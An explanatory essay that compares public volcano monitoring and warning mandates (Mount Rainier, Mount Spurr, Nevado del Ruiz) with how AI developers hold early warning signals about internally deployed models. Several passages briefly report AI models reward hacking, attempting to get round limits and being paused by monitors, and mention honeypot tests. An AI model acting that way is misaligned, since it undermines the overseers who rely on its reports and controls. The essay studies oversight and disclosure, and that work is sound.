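# Who holds the warning signals for volcanoes and for AI

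## What it means to hold a warning signal

In many countries, a public observatory monitors volcanoes and warns people when one becomes dangerous. The early signs of danger from advanced AI appear inside the companies that build it, often in models that nobody outside can use. The two arrangements differ in who sees a sign of danger first and what they must do about it.

At 1:29 in the morning on July 8, 2025, small earthquakes began under Mount Rainier, an ice-covered volcano in Washington State. They soon came at up to several a minute, compared with the usual rate of about nine a month. Some 20 seismic stations stand on or near the mountain. When more than four of them pick up shaking within a few seconds, a computer registers an earthquake and estimates its place and size. If the estimate is good enough, the computer posts the earthquake to a public catalogue at once, and a human analyst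 checks it later. *Mount Rainier earthquake swarm of July, 2025* (2025), from the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, describes this procedure, which let anyone online see some of the earthquakes before a seismologist had looked at them. At 9:26 the same morning the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal earth-science agency, published the *Cascades Volcano Observatory Information Statement* (2025), which gave the rate and depth of the earthquakes and the agency's view that they were no cause for concern. The volcano's alert level, which rates how active or threatening it is on a fixed public scale, stayed at "normal".

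A year later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. Only a limited group inside the company could use it. A separate monitoring system reviews the whole run of the model's actions and can pause the session and alert the user if they look like an attempt to get round a limit. The user, a member of staff, then decides whether the model may continue. No public catalogue lists these alerts. Outsiders learned about the monitor from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, posted on July 20, 2026. The same post disclosed that the company had earlier paused the model over behaviour its tests had missed. Staff had regained access several weeks before the post appeared.

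### Signal, holder, mandate

A warning signal is an observation that raises the estimated chance of a later harm. The increase can be small, and the harm may never happen. The holder is the person or organization that has the signal first and decides whether others see it. At Mount Rainier, the holders had made most of that decision in advance by connecting their computers to a public website, while OpenAI decides on each disclosure separately.

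A mandate is a legal duty on a named body to monitor a hazard, warn of it, or both. USGS has one for volcanoes in the United States. A company may hold a signal that no law requires it to pass on, and an agency may have a duty to warn of a hazard it cannot observe.

### What unrest looks like

Volcanologists use the word unrest for activity at a volcano above its normal background, such as earthquakes, ground swelling or gas, which may or may not end in an eruption. As magma, gas and hot water move underground, they either break rock, which produces high-frequency earthquakes, or make cracks vibrate, which produces low-frequency ones or a continuous shaking called tremor. Most of these earthquakes are below magnitude 2 or 3 and less than 10 kilometres deep, according to *Monitoring Volcano Seismicity*, an archived USGS page, and they tend to come in swarms of dozens to hundreds. The ground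 may also swell slightly, new hot patches may appear, and the mix of gases from the vents may change. Scientists cannot tell from these signs what type or size of eruption to expect, according to USGS's *How can we tell when a volcano will erupt*.

USGS's *Restful or restless* (2024) explains that scientists need a record of a volcano's usual activity, ideally over several years, to recognize unusual activity. Even with that record, unusual activity may not lead to an eruption. In 1980 magma pushed into the crust at Long Valley in California, with dramatic earthquakes and ground deformation, but no eruption followed. Campi Flegrei in Italy has shown signs of unrest for over 60 years.

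The Mount Rainier swarm was the largest on record there, with 41 located earthquakes an hour at its peak, but USGS still classed it as normal background. USGS scientists thought the most likely cause was water moving above the magma chamber. The ground had not deformed, and the earthquakes had not moved closer to the surface or changed in character. Either change in the earthquakes would have worried the scientists more. So the swarm barely counts as a warning signal. The judgement rests on a short record, though, since good monitoring of the volcano began only in the late 1980s and its last eruption was about a thousand years ago.

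### The counterparts inside an AI company

Capability test results are the most familiar kind of AI warning signal. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, tests each new model on tasks in fields such as programming, AI research, hacking and biology. A sudden jump in a score suggests that the model could now do, or help a person do, harm that was previously out of reach. To judge whether such harm will actually happen, the developer looks at misbehaviour in training and testing. A model may "reward hack", which means collecting the reward for a task without doing it properly. Staff may also set up a "honeypot", a staged situation in which the model appears to have a chance to misbehave unobserved.

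*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for companies by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), includes both kinds of evidence and sorts the indicators of danger under means, motive and opportunity. It covers dangerous employees as well as dangerous models, so it also calls for security records: violations of security rules, logs of who used what, and the results of attempts to break the company's own defences. An alert that a person or a model has tried to open files without permission is one such record.

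Records of how the company uses its own models are the least dramatic of these signals. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to reveal how long their models typically run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. If the typical run grew from minutes to days while the share of changes reviewed fell, the risk would have gone up even though nothing had yet gone wrong.

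The idea of a background level applies less well to AI. A volcano remains the same volcano for decades, but a company can retrain an internal model on its own code, connect it to new tools and split it into variants. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that changes which look minor one at a time can add up to a large shift in ability between two assessments. Also, once models score close to full marks on a test, the test can no longer register a jump in ability.

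### Why the signals appear inside first

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that made it, whether or not it is ever released to the public. Employees use the model for work such as writing code, analysing experiments or producing data to train its successor. Kwon and Casper reserve the term for systems that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, because a model sold to the public may also do such work. The internal version often has fewer restrictions than the one customers get. Some companies keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal model may be able to read the company's code or launch a training run, so it could cause harm before any release.

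Companies use models internally first partly out of caution, because they need time to test a model before selling it. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for roughly six months. Anthropic, a rival developer, used an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally from February 24, 2026 and announced the model on April 7. It then gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic had no plan to sell the model generally, because the model could find and exploit software flaws.

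Companies also have commercial reasons to keep a model internal. Stix and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies may have strong incentives never to release their best systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. The most common reason, raised in 12 interviews, was that a released model helps competitors. In ten interviews, researchers mentioned scarce computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot run the company's own experiments; one researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. But the need for revenue also came up in ten interviews,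 and a startup founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assume, because labs have to show their investors growth. The sample is small and ten participants came through personal contacts and referrals, so the reasons given are more informative than the counts.

By late 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. That article summarizes Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report that drew on more than two dozen sources. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays reports that the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, but outsiders have no independent way to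 check this.

Information about a public model gets out whether its maker likes it or not, because users complain, researchers probe it, and journalists and competitors take an interest. Kwon and Casper observe that information about an internal model comes out only when the company chooses. Outsiders therefore lack the record of normal operations they would need to notice something odd. Even for AI in general, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes limited visibility into how developers identify, evaluate and manage risks in practice.

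Companies have some good reasons for disclosing little. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of internal use can reveal research strategy, and that news of a rival moving its computing power to internal research might push others to race. Details of safeguards can also help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade them. The researchers propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted outsiders in confidence. This seems right for much of the material, though it leaves the public dependent on whoever reads the confidential part. Seismologists don't face the same risk, because publishing earthquake records can't help anyone cause an eruption.

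### From signal to warning

A signal is of little use until somebody acts on it. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) describes a warning system as four linked elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication by an official source, and preparedness to respond. If one element fails, the whole system could fail, according to UNDRR's *Early warning system*. A single signal can get lost at any of five steps: someone senses it, someone interprets it, someone tells an authority, someone tells the public, and people act.

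Warning signals go undetected when the instrument to measure them is missing. USGS recommends installing equipment while a volcano is quiet so that it records the first signs of unrest, but even well-instrumented Mount Rainier had no dedicated continuous gas sampling when its earthquake swarm began. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests also had a gap, which became apparent only when staff used the model.

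Interpreting a warning signal takes people and time. Ten days into the Rainier swarm, computers had recorded about 1,200 earthquakes and analysts had worked through 780, starting with the larger and more unusual ones. A more sensitive search of the same recordings found about 8,800. At an AI company, the person interpreting the signal may be the one user who receives the alert and has to decide whether it is false.

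To warn an authority, scientists have to simplify what they know, sometimes to a single word such as "Red". One volcano scientist interviewed for *Volcano alert level systems* objected that "you can't just project a ten-dimensional problem down to one dimension" and expect to keep the complexity. With AI, the warning may not get outside the company. In its safety framework, one developer says only that it "aims" to share relevant information with government if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks that passage down as vague.

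Even a public warning does not reach everyone. *Why people matter in 21st century hydrology* cites a finding by Thieken and colleagues that up to 35% of survey respondents in the areas affected by Germany's July 2021 floods had received no warning. Storm Daniel killed over 4,300 people in Libya, although television forecasts had predicted its landfall at least four days ahead. Poor communication was one of several causes, according to *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence*.

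People who receive a warning may still not act on it. Vietnamese health officials can learn of a possible outbreak a day or two early through reports of unusual events, but "most of the time we do not act strongly on that", one officer admitted in a consultation for *Assessing policy readiness for climate-informed infectious disease early warning systems in Vietnam*. An AI developer, unlike a volcanologist, can switch the hazard off, as OpenAI did for a time. It can also detect a signal, interpret it, act on it and consider the matter closed before any outsider hears of it.

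How far a signal travels depends a good deal on the answers to four questions:

1. Who has the instruments? For an internal AI model these are the tests, monitors and logs, and whoever runs them decides what to look for.
2. Who has the data? A company may own the sensors and share the readings, or let outsiders run a test and keep the logs to itself.
3. Who must tell whom, and how fast? A duty to inform a regulator in confidence does nothing directly for the public, and a deadline helps only if it falls before the harm.
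4. Who can speak without the holder's permission? Any seismologist could take the public Rainier catalogue and dispute the official reading of it. For a model in internal use, the people who know enough to disagree are mostly the company's own employees, along with any outsiders it has let in.

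## The United States: a public agency that must warn

The US Geological Survey's duty to warn people about volcanoes rests on a few lines of a 1974 disaster relief law. Those lines, now in title 42 of the U.S. Code, mention neither the agency nor volcanoes. They require the President to make sure that the relevant federal agencies are ready to warn state and local officials of disasters. The President must also have agencies give state and local governments technical help so that warnings are timely and effective. The President "is authorized", but not required, to use federal communications systems to warn the public directly.

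Chiewphasa recounts in *Kaboom! Volcano Hazards Mitigation as Government Information* that the director of the USGS became responsible, by delegation, for warnings of "an earthquake, volcanic eruption, landslide, or other geologic catastrophe". People usually call the law behind this delegation the Stafford Act, after amendments that Congress passed in 1988.

Federal agencies describe the duty more broadly than the statute does. *Volcano Hazards Program Research and Monitoring*, a programme entry by the White House budget office (OMB), refers to a mandate to issue "timely warnings" to both emergency managers and the people affected. *U.S. Geological Survey Volcano Hazards Program* (Stovall, Wilkins and colleagues, 2016) also includes the public. The difference rarely matters in practice because USGS publishes its warnings. But the statute sets no deadline for a warning and no threshold of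 evidence, so an agency could comply with its text by being ready to warn and judging that the moment had not come.

The delegation does make USGS responsible for volcano warnings. The National Research Council's *Review of the U.S. Geological Survey's Volcano Hazards Program* (2000) describes the agency as "expressly and uniquely empowered" to issue timely warnings of volcanic disasters. The statute is less explicit than "expressly" suggests, but "uniquely" is useful because it tells county officials which agency to expect a warning from.

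### The 2019 law

The 1974 provision requires agencies to be ready to warn but does not require them to monitor anything. For years the Federal Aviation Administration helped pay for volcano monitoring, because ash can shut down jet engines. Its funding of $2.7 million a year ended after fiscal year 2008. In April 2009 Senators Lisa Murkowski and Mark Begich of Alaska introduced a bill for a national warning system. That bill failed, as did later versions. On May 17, 2018, Kīlauea in Hawaii sent ash more than 30,000 feet into the air, and the Senate passed the latest version the same day. Chiewphasa calls the timing a coincidence but argues that such bills generally advance only during a serious eruption. The bill became law in March 2019 as part of a larger act on public lands.

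Title 43 of the U.S. Code requires USGS to set up a National Volcano Early Warning and Monitoring System to "monitor, warn, and protect" citizens from "undue and avoidable harm". The system must have a round-the-clock watch office, a national data centre and a grants programme for outside research. USGS had 180 days to send Congress a five-year plan, and it must report on its activities every year. A 2022 amendment brought in the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which tracks airborne volcanic ash.

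The law leaves much to judgement. Its stated objective is to monitor every US volcano at a level "commensurate with the threat", but it sets no number of instruments for any volcano and no deadline for installing them. Scientists decide when to raise an alert level. USGS may, but need not, take on universities and state agencies as partners. The law also does not require USGS to open the data centre to the public.

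Even so, the 2019 law makes one agency responsible for both running the instruments and issuing warnings. But California's office for AI incident reports depends on companies to report what their own monitoring has detected.

### From instrument to notice

USGS runs five observatories: Alaska, California, Cascades, Hawaiian and Yellowstone. The Alaska observatory also covers the Northern Mariana Islands, in the western Pacific, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Volcano Early Warning and Monitoring System* (2025). It is a joint programme of USGS, the University of Alaska Fairbanks and the state's geological survey, and its notices usually list a USGS scientist and a university scientist as contacts.

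Magma produces several kinds of signal, so a well-equipped volcano has several kinds of instrument. Seismometers locate earthquakes. Infrasound sensors detect explosions from sound too low for people to hear. Satellite positioning receivers, such as GPS, measure how the ground moves. In KCAW's *Alaska Volcano Observatory team repairs GPS system tracking Mt. Edgecumbe* (2026), a local radio report, an observatory engineer explained that if two stations on opposite sides of a volcano move apart and upwards, magma may be filling a chamber below, and if they move together and down, the chamber may be deflating. A radar satellite can measure the same movement without ground equipment, but at Edgecumbe it passes only once every 12 days and is less accurate over snow. To measure gas, scientists often have to fly over the volcano with sensors, which they can do only in good weather.

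Someone also has to watch the data overnight. Papers that USGS (2025) prepared for the warning system's advisory committee list a "volcano night watch" by the National Earthquake Information Center, another part of the agency. As of July 2025, USGS was still setting up an information service that it expected to serve as both the watch office and the data centre required by the 2019 law.

When scientists conclude that a volcano's state has changed, they move it up or down a four-level alert scale for people on the ground. They use a parallel colour code for aviation.

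| Alert level | Usual colour code | What the alert level means |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Green | Typical background activity, no eruption |
| Advisory | Yellow | Unrest above the known background, or activity that has dropped after an eruption but could pick up again |
| Watch | Orange | Escalating unrest with a greater chance of eruption, or an eruption that poses limited hazards |
| Warning | Red | A hazardous eruption that is imminent, under way or suspected |

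The two scales usually move together, but they can differ because pilots and residents face different hazards. A lava flow that threatens houses may put hardly any ash in the air. A high level also does not always mean that something worse is coming. Great Sitkin, a remote Alaskan volcano, was at "watch" in July 2026 because lava had been oozing slowly into its crater for five years.

Observatories announce a change of level in a formal notice. A typical example, the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *AVO/USGS Volcanic Activity Notice* (2024) for Mount Spurr, gives the old and new levels, the observations behind the change, the scientists' view of what may follow, and two telephone numbers. It then repeats the text in a numbered format for aviation, with a field for the height of any ash cloud. Observatories also publish daily or weekly updates, and "information statements" when they need to explain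 something but the level hasn't changed. Once ash is in the air, NOAA's advisory centres in Anchorage and Washington, two of nine such centres worldwide, warn aircraft about it.

USGS emails its notices to anyone who signs up, so a hotel owner can read the same text as the governor. The agency also keeps a searchable archive of old notices, and its observatories post monitoring data and camera images on their websites' volcano pages. Outside scientists can often see the measurements as well as the official conclusion, as they can for Mount Rainier.

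Some other countries have public observatories that are less open. Indonesia's volcano agency, for example, monitors the country's volcanoes and publishes their alert levels and regular activity reports, but outside researchers have generally had to ask it for the underlying seismic recordings. Residents still get a warning, but a scientist who doubts it has less data to check it with.

### Who decides on evacuation

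USGS warns, and civil authorities decide what to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Hawaii's Active Volcanoes* (2025) lists evacuations, orders to shelter indoors and the closure of land or airspace among the steps authorities may take based on the agency's information. During the 2018 eruption of Kīlauea, the governor of Hawaii issued an emergency declaration to get 60,000 gallons of flammable pentane out of a geothermal power plant, which lava later surrounded. The eruption destroyed more than 700 homes but killed nobody.

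Chiewphasa notes that some countries instead put volcanologists at the forefront of evacuation decisions. In the United States, scientists can report a one-in-two chance of an eruption without also having to decide whether that justifies evacuating a town. This arrangement depends on officials understanding what such a probability means. The National Research Council therefore urged USGS to build working relationships with local emergency managers before a crisis, partly by helping them write their plans.

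The Council wanted more university researchers to join crisis teams, but thought they should avoid giving the press or officials opinions that conflict with those of the coordinating agency, because this could add to local confusion. That concern is reasonable, since people deciding whether to leave home are badly placed to judge a dispute between volcanologists. The advice applied especially to work abroad, where USGS has an aid programme for volcanic crises. It was only a recommendation, and scientists outside the team would still be free to say what they liked.

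### Mount Spurr, 2024–25

Mount Spurr is an ice-covered volcano about 120 kilometres west of Anchorage, Alaska's largest city. In 1953 and 1992 a vent on its side called Crater Peak erupted explosively and dropped a few millimetres of ash on communities in the region. The volcano became restless again in early 2024, when its seismic stations had been down for months. The observatory first noted the increase in earthquakes in April, after engineers had repaired the stations. Positioning receivers recorded the ground moving upwards and outwards from March.

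The Alaska Volcano Observatory published its *Mount Spurr activity Information Statement July 3, 2024* (2024) while the volcano's alert level was still "normal". The observatory reported a new lake of about an acre in the summit crater and a possible small intrusion of magma. Gas emissions were low and earthquakes were becoming less frequent, so its scientists did not think an eruption had become much more likely.

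On October 9 the Alaska Volcano Observatory (2024) published a longer statement. It had located more than 900 earthquakes since the start of the year, and it now thought that new magma had arrived beneath the volcano. The level remained "normal", and the observatory said the rate and size of the earthquakes had not changed significantly since April. On October 16 it raised the level to "advisory" and the colour code to yellow, citing a "subtle increase" in the rate and size of earthquakes over the past few weeks. The two statements suggest that people made a close judgement after looking again at their data. No fixed number of earthquakes triggered the change. The observatory also noted that such unrest often dies down without an eruption.

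Over the winter the evidence became more worrying. The Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Spurr unrest 2024*, a chronology of the episode, records over 2,700 earthquakes by February 6, 2025. By then the ground near the volcano had moved about six centimetres. Scientists rated an eruption at Crater Peak and no eruption as equally likely. On March 7 and 11 they flew over the volcano and measured much more gas than before, including very high levels of carbon dioxide at Crater Peak.

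The next day the Alaska Volcano Observatory published its most serious assessment. It ranked an explosive eruption like those of 1953 and 1992 as the most likely of three outcomes, ahead of a smaller eruption or no eruption (Alaska Volcano Observatory, 2025). The summary, *Likelihood of Mount Spurr eruption in the next few weeks or months*, called an eruption "likely, but not certain" within weeks or months. Scientists expected further signs first, since in 1992 the signs had changed about three weeks before the first eruption, but they warned that the volcano might erupt with little or no notice.

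The alert level stayed at "advisory" from October, when the observatory said there were "no indications that an eruption is imminent", to March, when it said an eruption was "likely". The observatory would have raised the level to "watch" or "warning" if the data had suggested an eruption within hours or days. Anyone who followed only the alert level, and not the written statements, would have missed the most important change of the episode.

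The volcano did not erupt. On April 17 the observatory reported that the chance of an eruption had fallen somewhat, because earthquakes and ground movement had slowed since early March. By May 30 it thought the magma had most likely stalled. On August 20, 2025, after 308 days at "advisory", the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *AVO/USGS Volcanic Activity Notice* (2025) returned the volcano to "normal" and green. The scientists still warned of possibly dangerous carbon dioxide inside Crater Peak.

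The forecast, "likely, but not certain", allowed for the possibility that the volcano would not erupt, so it would be unfair to call it a false alarm. One outcome cannot show whether the odds were right. That would take many similar forecasts and their outcomes, and USGS at least leaves a public record that someone could use to make the comparison.

### Volcanoes with too few instruments

USGS considers 161 US volcanoes threatening, and ranks 18 of them as "very high" threat and another 39 as "high". In 2024 it directly monitored only about 70 of the 161, according to a budget summary from its parent department, the Department of the Interior (2024). Many of the rest are remote, and the law calls only for monitoring in proportion to the threat, so the shortfall is less serious than it sounds. A more telling figure is the 34 high-threat or very-high-threat volcanoes that USGS picked out for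 new or better equipment in its five-year plan. USGS says that without enough money, some or all of these may remain under-monitored, and it might then be unable to give sufficient warning.

An agency asking for funds has a reason to stress such gaps, but its routine notices also report them. In July 2026 Mount Kupreanof in Alaska was at "advisory" because of earthquakes, and the Alaska Volcano Observatory (2026) had no real-time network there. The nearest working seismometers were 27 kilometres away, at another volcano, and cloud had blocked the satellite view. The observatory was also relying on passing pilots and sailors. An update from the Alaska Volcano Observatory (2026) reports that by mid-August the observatory had installed a temporary station, which sent data only intermittently to save its battery.

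Installed equipment also breaks. Two of the four positioning stations at Mount Edgecumbe began to fail in December 2025, and bad weather kept the crew from repairing them until February. A duty to warn does not help much while the seismometers are down, as was already clear at Spurr.

### Money

The 2019 law authorized $55 million to improve the national warning system over fiscal years 2019 to 2023. Congress provides the money through separate appropriations, and USGS never received the full amount that way. After the 2018 Kīlauea eruption, USGS did receive a larger sum, $73.4 million in special funds, to repair the monitoring network and replace the Hawaiian observatory's damaged facilities.

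The authorization then lapsed. The text of the law in PolicyRisk's *National Volcano Early Warning and Monitoring System* (2026), last updated in September 2026, still lists 2023 as the final authorized year for USGS. Two bills introduced in 2025 would renew the authorization, one with $75 million in total until fiscal year 2033 and the other with $55 million for 2026 to 2030. The observatories remain open because Congress can fund a programme without a current authorization. For fiscal year 2025, the Interior Department requested $39.7 million for the whole volcano programme, slightly more than the programme was then receiving.

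The larger threat has come from the annual budget. For fiscal year 2026 President Trump requested $891.6 million for USGS as a whole, and Congress appropriated $1.420 billion, close to the previous year's level, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The administration proposed cuts again for 2027. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that a House committee resisted them in its June 2026 funding recommendations. The worst cuts had not happened, but an observatory cannot easily wait for a final budget before hiring seismologists and planning helicopter work in Alaska. The advisory committee's papers from July 2025 already mentioned staffing shortages and listed budget, hiring and future staffing as unknowns.

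### The cost of speaking up

A warning can itself cause harm. The ski town of Mammoth Lakes in eastern California lies beside the Long Valley caldera, a large volcanic depression where magma had pushed into the crust in 1980. In May 1982, after further earthquakes, USGS issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest level on the scale then in use. No eruption followed, but tourism and the property market suffered, and many residents blamed the agency. It is hard to say how much of the loss the notice caused, because the earthquakes alone were enough to put off some visitors and buyers.

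USGS scientists had reason to issue the notice, but residents also had reason to be angry, since even a sensible response to the evidence could have taken away people's livelihoods for an eruption that never came. An agency with no duty to warn might have decided to keep quiet next time. USGS could not do that, at least in principle, because the statute required it to warn, though it could still decide how much evidence was enough.

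## From Nevado del Ruiz to Pinatubo: before and after public monitoring

Colombian officials also feared a costly false alarm in 1985, and had no volcano observatory to advise them. On the night of November 13, Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano about 130 kilometres from Bogotá, erupted. The eruption was fairly small, but it melted part of the ice and sent lahars, fast flows of mud and rock, down the river valleys. They killed more than 20,000 of the 29,000 people in the town of Armero and about 1,800 in Chinchiná, on the other side of the volcano. Published death tolls for the disaster range from about 23,000 to 25,000.

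The June 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, in the Philippines, was far larger than that of Nevado del Ruiz. About a million people lived in the region, and fewer than 300 died. By then, government scientists had been monitoring Pinatubo with instruments for about ten weeks. Monitoring explains part of the difference in deaths, but people in Colombia also had warnings that they did not use.

Barry Voight, an American geologist who worked on Ruiz after the eruption, became the disaster's main chronicler. In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (1990), he blamed "cumulative human error" rather than bad luck or faulty technology. His chronology of the year before the eruption, published in Spanish in *Desastres y Sociedad* (1996), from the Red de Estudios Sociales en Prevención de Desastres en América Latina, shows how many people had some of the warning information.

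### A year of borrowed instruments

In November 1984 people felt earthquakes near the summit of Nevado del Ruiz, and climbers noticed unusually strong gas vents in the crater. The region's only working seismograph broke down on February 23, 1985. Two weeks later John Tomblin, a seismologist from the UN's disaster relief office, inspected the volcano and concluded that it was showing the typical signs of a coming sizeable eruption. He recommended installing a seismograph at once. He told INGEOMINAS, Colombia's national geology and mining institute, that it had an obligation to monitor the volcano and map the hazard. Civil Defence, the national emergency agency, had to plan the evacuation.

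So at least one expert thought a public body already had the job. But Diego Gómez Martínez, a volcanologist at the institute's successor, told Flórez and Garzón that Colombia "didn't even have an institution in charge of volcanoes" in 1985. INGEOMINAS was short of people who knew volcanoes, and when Minard Hall, a volcanologist from Ecuador, visited in early May, nobody was monitoring Ruiz.

A small network was running by July 20. A Colombian electricity company and Costa Rica provided seismographs, USGS sent missing parts, the UN disaster office covered the expense, and Swiss seismologists got the equipment working. One of them, Bruno Martinelli, found that the four seismographs were poorly placed and needed moving. INGEOMINAS had also asked USGS for experts, but the agency was busy with volcanoes at home. "We can spare no one from the Hawaii or Cascades Observatories," a USGS official wrote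 to the UN (quoted in Augliere, 2016, *Benchmarks*).

UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, was ready to send volcanologists and instruments if Colombia formally asked, and Colombia's delegate there told the foreign minister so in a letter on June 26. The letter resurfaced nearly two months later, attached to a note from the education minister to a regional governor. In the note, the minister wrote that UNESCO wanted a request to stop the volcano's reactivation.

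The network could not support a quick warning. Its seismographs recorded on drums of smoked paper, which somebody had to change by hand every day. INGEOMINAS owned most of the stations and sent its records to Bogotá for analysis. The other two belonged to a volcanic risk committee that local companies, universities and worried residents had set up in Manizales, the nearest big city. Two stations are too few to work out where an earthquake started, yet around the beginning of October the two groups were still not sharing their data. A Costa Rican scientist began measuring ground movement on October 10, but apparently nobody analysed the readings until after the eruption.

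USGS later proposed six seismographs that would transmit their data. It spent weeks negotiating with the US government's foreign disaster aid office over whether to spend about $40,000 or $10,000. They settled on the lower figure, and by November 7 two seismologists were ready to leave with one instrument. But Colombian troops had just stormed the Palace of Justice in Bogotá to retake it from guerrillas, and US officials decided not to send government employees into the country. After the disaster, the US military billed the same aid office $2.1 million for aircraft.

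### The hazard map

Scientists could see without new instruments that Armero was in danger. In 1845 a lahar had killed about 1,000 people in the valley and crossed the future site of the town, and the Colombian naturalist Joaquín Acosta had described it in print. INGEOMINAS had published a study of the volcano's geology three years before the crisis. In May 1985 Hall remarked that good maps of the area existed but that nobody planned to start a hazard assessment.

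The work began in earnest after September 11, when steam explosions dropped ash on Manizales and a debris flow ran 27 kilometres down one of the rivers that lead to Armero. INGEOMINAS finished a preliminary map on October 7, seven months after Tomblin had called for one. According to the National Research Council's *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, the map showed mud covering all of Armero, and an accompanying report put the chance of catastrophic lahars at 100 percent if Ruiz erupted. Government officials called the map too alarmist, and members of Congress complained that INGEOMINAS and Civil Defence might frighten the public. The national newspaper El Espectador printed a simplified version on its front page anyway.

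Accounts differ on how well the message got through. The National Research Council team, which visited in early 1986, reported that maps had gone to every town at risk and that thousands of leaflets had been distributed. The leaflet for Tolima, the department that includes Armero, had advice to leave the riverbanks and stay high in the hills if a mudflow came, but it also covered ash, gas, explosions and burning rock. According to Voight's chronology, the map came too late for anyone to prepare detailed local versions that could have made the danger plain to town officials. Both accounts may be right. A family cannot learn from a map on an office wall how fast the mud will come or which hill to climb, and even the Civil Defence volunteers who toured the towns lacked detailed information about lahars. Regional officials had arranged to go through each town's evacuation plan with its mayor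 on November 15.

### November 13

The volcano blew out steam and ash at 3:06 in the afternoon. The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) reconstructs what people did next, though its investigators could not confirm every report. The regional head of Civil Defence in Ibagué, the capital of Tolima, heard within about an hour. The regional director of INGEOMINAS advised preparing to evacuate. The regional emergency committee held its scheduled meeting at five o'clock. Members had the police and the Red Cross alert their local stations, then turned to the agenda, which included the meeting on November 15.

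Ash was falling on Armero by then. The local radio station and the priest urged people to stay calm, and the mayor also reassured them, according to USGS's *Volcano Watch — Lessons Learned from the Armero, Colombia Tragedy* (2009). Around 7:30 the Red Cross relayed word that conditions in northern Tolima were back to normal. By some accounts its Ibagué office also ordered Armero evacuated at about that time, but no systematic effort to warn residents followed.

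The main eruption began at 9:08. Two men tending a seismograph nine kilometres from the crater heard explosions and radioed Manizales. The governor of Caldas, the department on that side of the volcano, then declared a red alert along the rivers several times on commercial radio. In Tolima, the head of Civil Defence tried to order Armero's evacuation by radio but could not make contact. At about 10:30 he overheard officials in other towns telling Armero that an "avalanche" was coming and that people should leave.

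The mud arrived some time after 11. According to interviews, the mayor was on his radio at that moment, saying he did not think there was much danger. He reportedly thought mud moved slowly and would leave plenty of time. The National Research Council estimated that local officials had up to an hour and three-quarters to raise a general alarm, and that many residents could have walked to higher ground in under half an hour.

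### What a duty to monitor would have changed

Augliere writes that Armero could have evacuated if communications had not failed on the night of the eruption. Voight thinks enough messages arrived, by enough different routes, but the people who received them were unwilling to act. Voight's explanation fits the evidence better, since the Red Cross in Ibagué was still talking to its Armero office when the mud cut them off. Even so, officials would have struggled to persuade a whole town to go out into a storm at night with the electricity failing.

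Voight also doubts that better seismographs would have prevented the disaster. Before the afternoon explosion, the volcano was releasing only slightly more seismic energy than usual. Geologists who climbed to the crater on November 12 saw no clear sign of an imminent eruption. The shaking grew and changed in character after 3:06, and some experts thought a warning at very short notice might have been possible. Voight sees more value in detectors in the river valleys, which would have picked up the lahars themselves, though this became clear only after Armero was destroyed.

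If INGEOMINAS had held a funded legal duty to monitor volcanoes, it would probably have had instruments sooner, kept the records in one place and produced the map before the autumn. An earlier map would have mattered because the towns' planning had to wait for it. But the duty would not have made the national government willing to move thousands of people for an eruption that might never come. According to Voight, national and local authorities knew the risk and consciously decided not to evacuate until the danger was certain. They feared the expense, the looting and the political damage of being wrong. After that decision, the scientists had to detect the eruption rather than forecast it, and by then the mud was less than two hours away.

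### What people built afterwards

By the end of November 1985, Ruiz had six seismic stations that sent data automatically. *Active volcanism in Colombia and the role of the Servicio Geológico Colombiano*, by Gómez Martínez, López Vélez and colleagues, describes how a 1985 decree made INGEOMINAS the country's highest authority on geological risks and a resolution of February 5, 1986 founded a permanent observatory in Manizales.

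Warnings were still slow at first, even with instruments and a mandate in place. When Ruiz erupted again on January 4, 1986, officials took about three hours to warn the public, although a lahar could have hit some communities within 30 to 45 minutes. Few people left, according to the National Research Council's *Posteruption Hazard Watch and Disaster Planning* (1991). Under the plan at the time, the observatory told the president, whose emergency committee alone could order an evacuation. The order then passed through Civil Defence, the governor, the mayors and the police to the people who sounded the sirens. Scientists also wanted seven lahar detectors linked by satellite, at $290,000. The US agencies rejected the proposal as too expensive and too complicated, and Japan later supplied two simpler detectors.

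Colombia's later record is much better. When Ruiz erupted in 1989, scientists had already told local people to expect it, and nobody died. In November 2008 another volcano, Nevado del Huila, erupted and produced one of the largest lahars on record. More than 4,000 people left the town of Belalcázar in time. Gómez Martínez and colleagues count ten deaths, all among people who had not followed evacuation orders.

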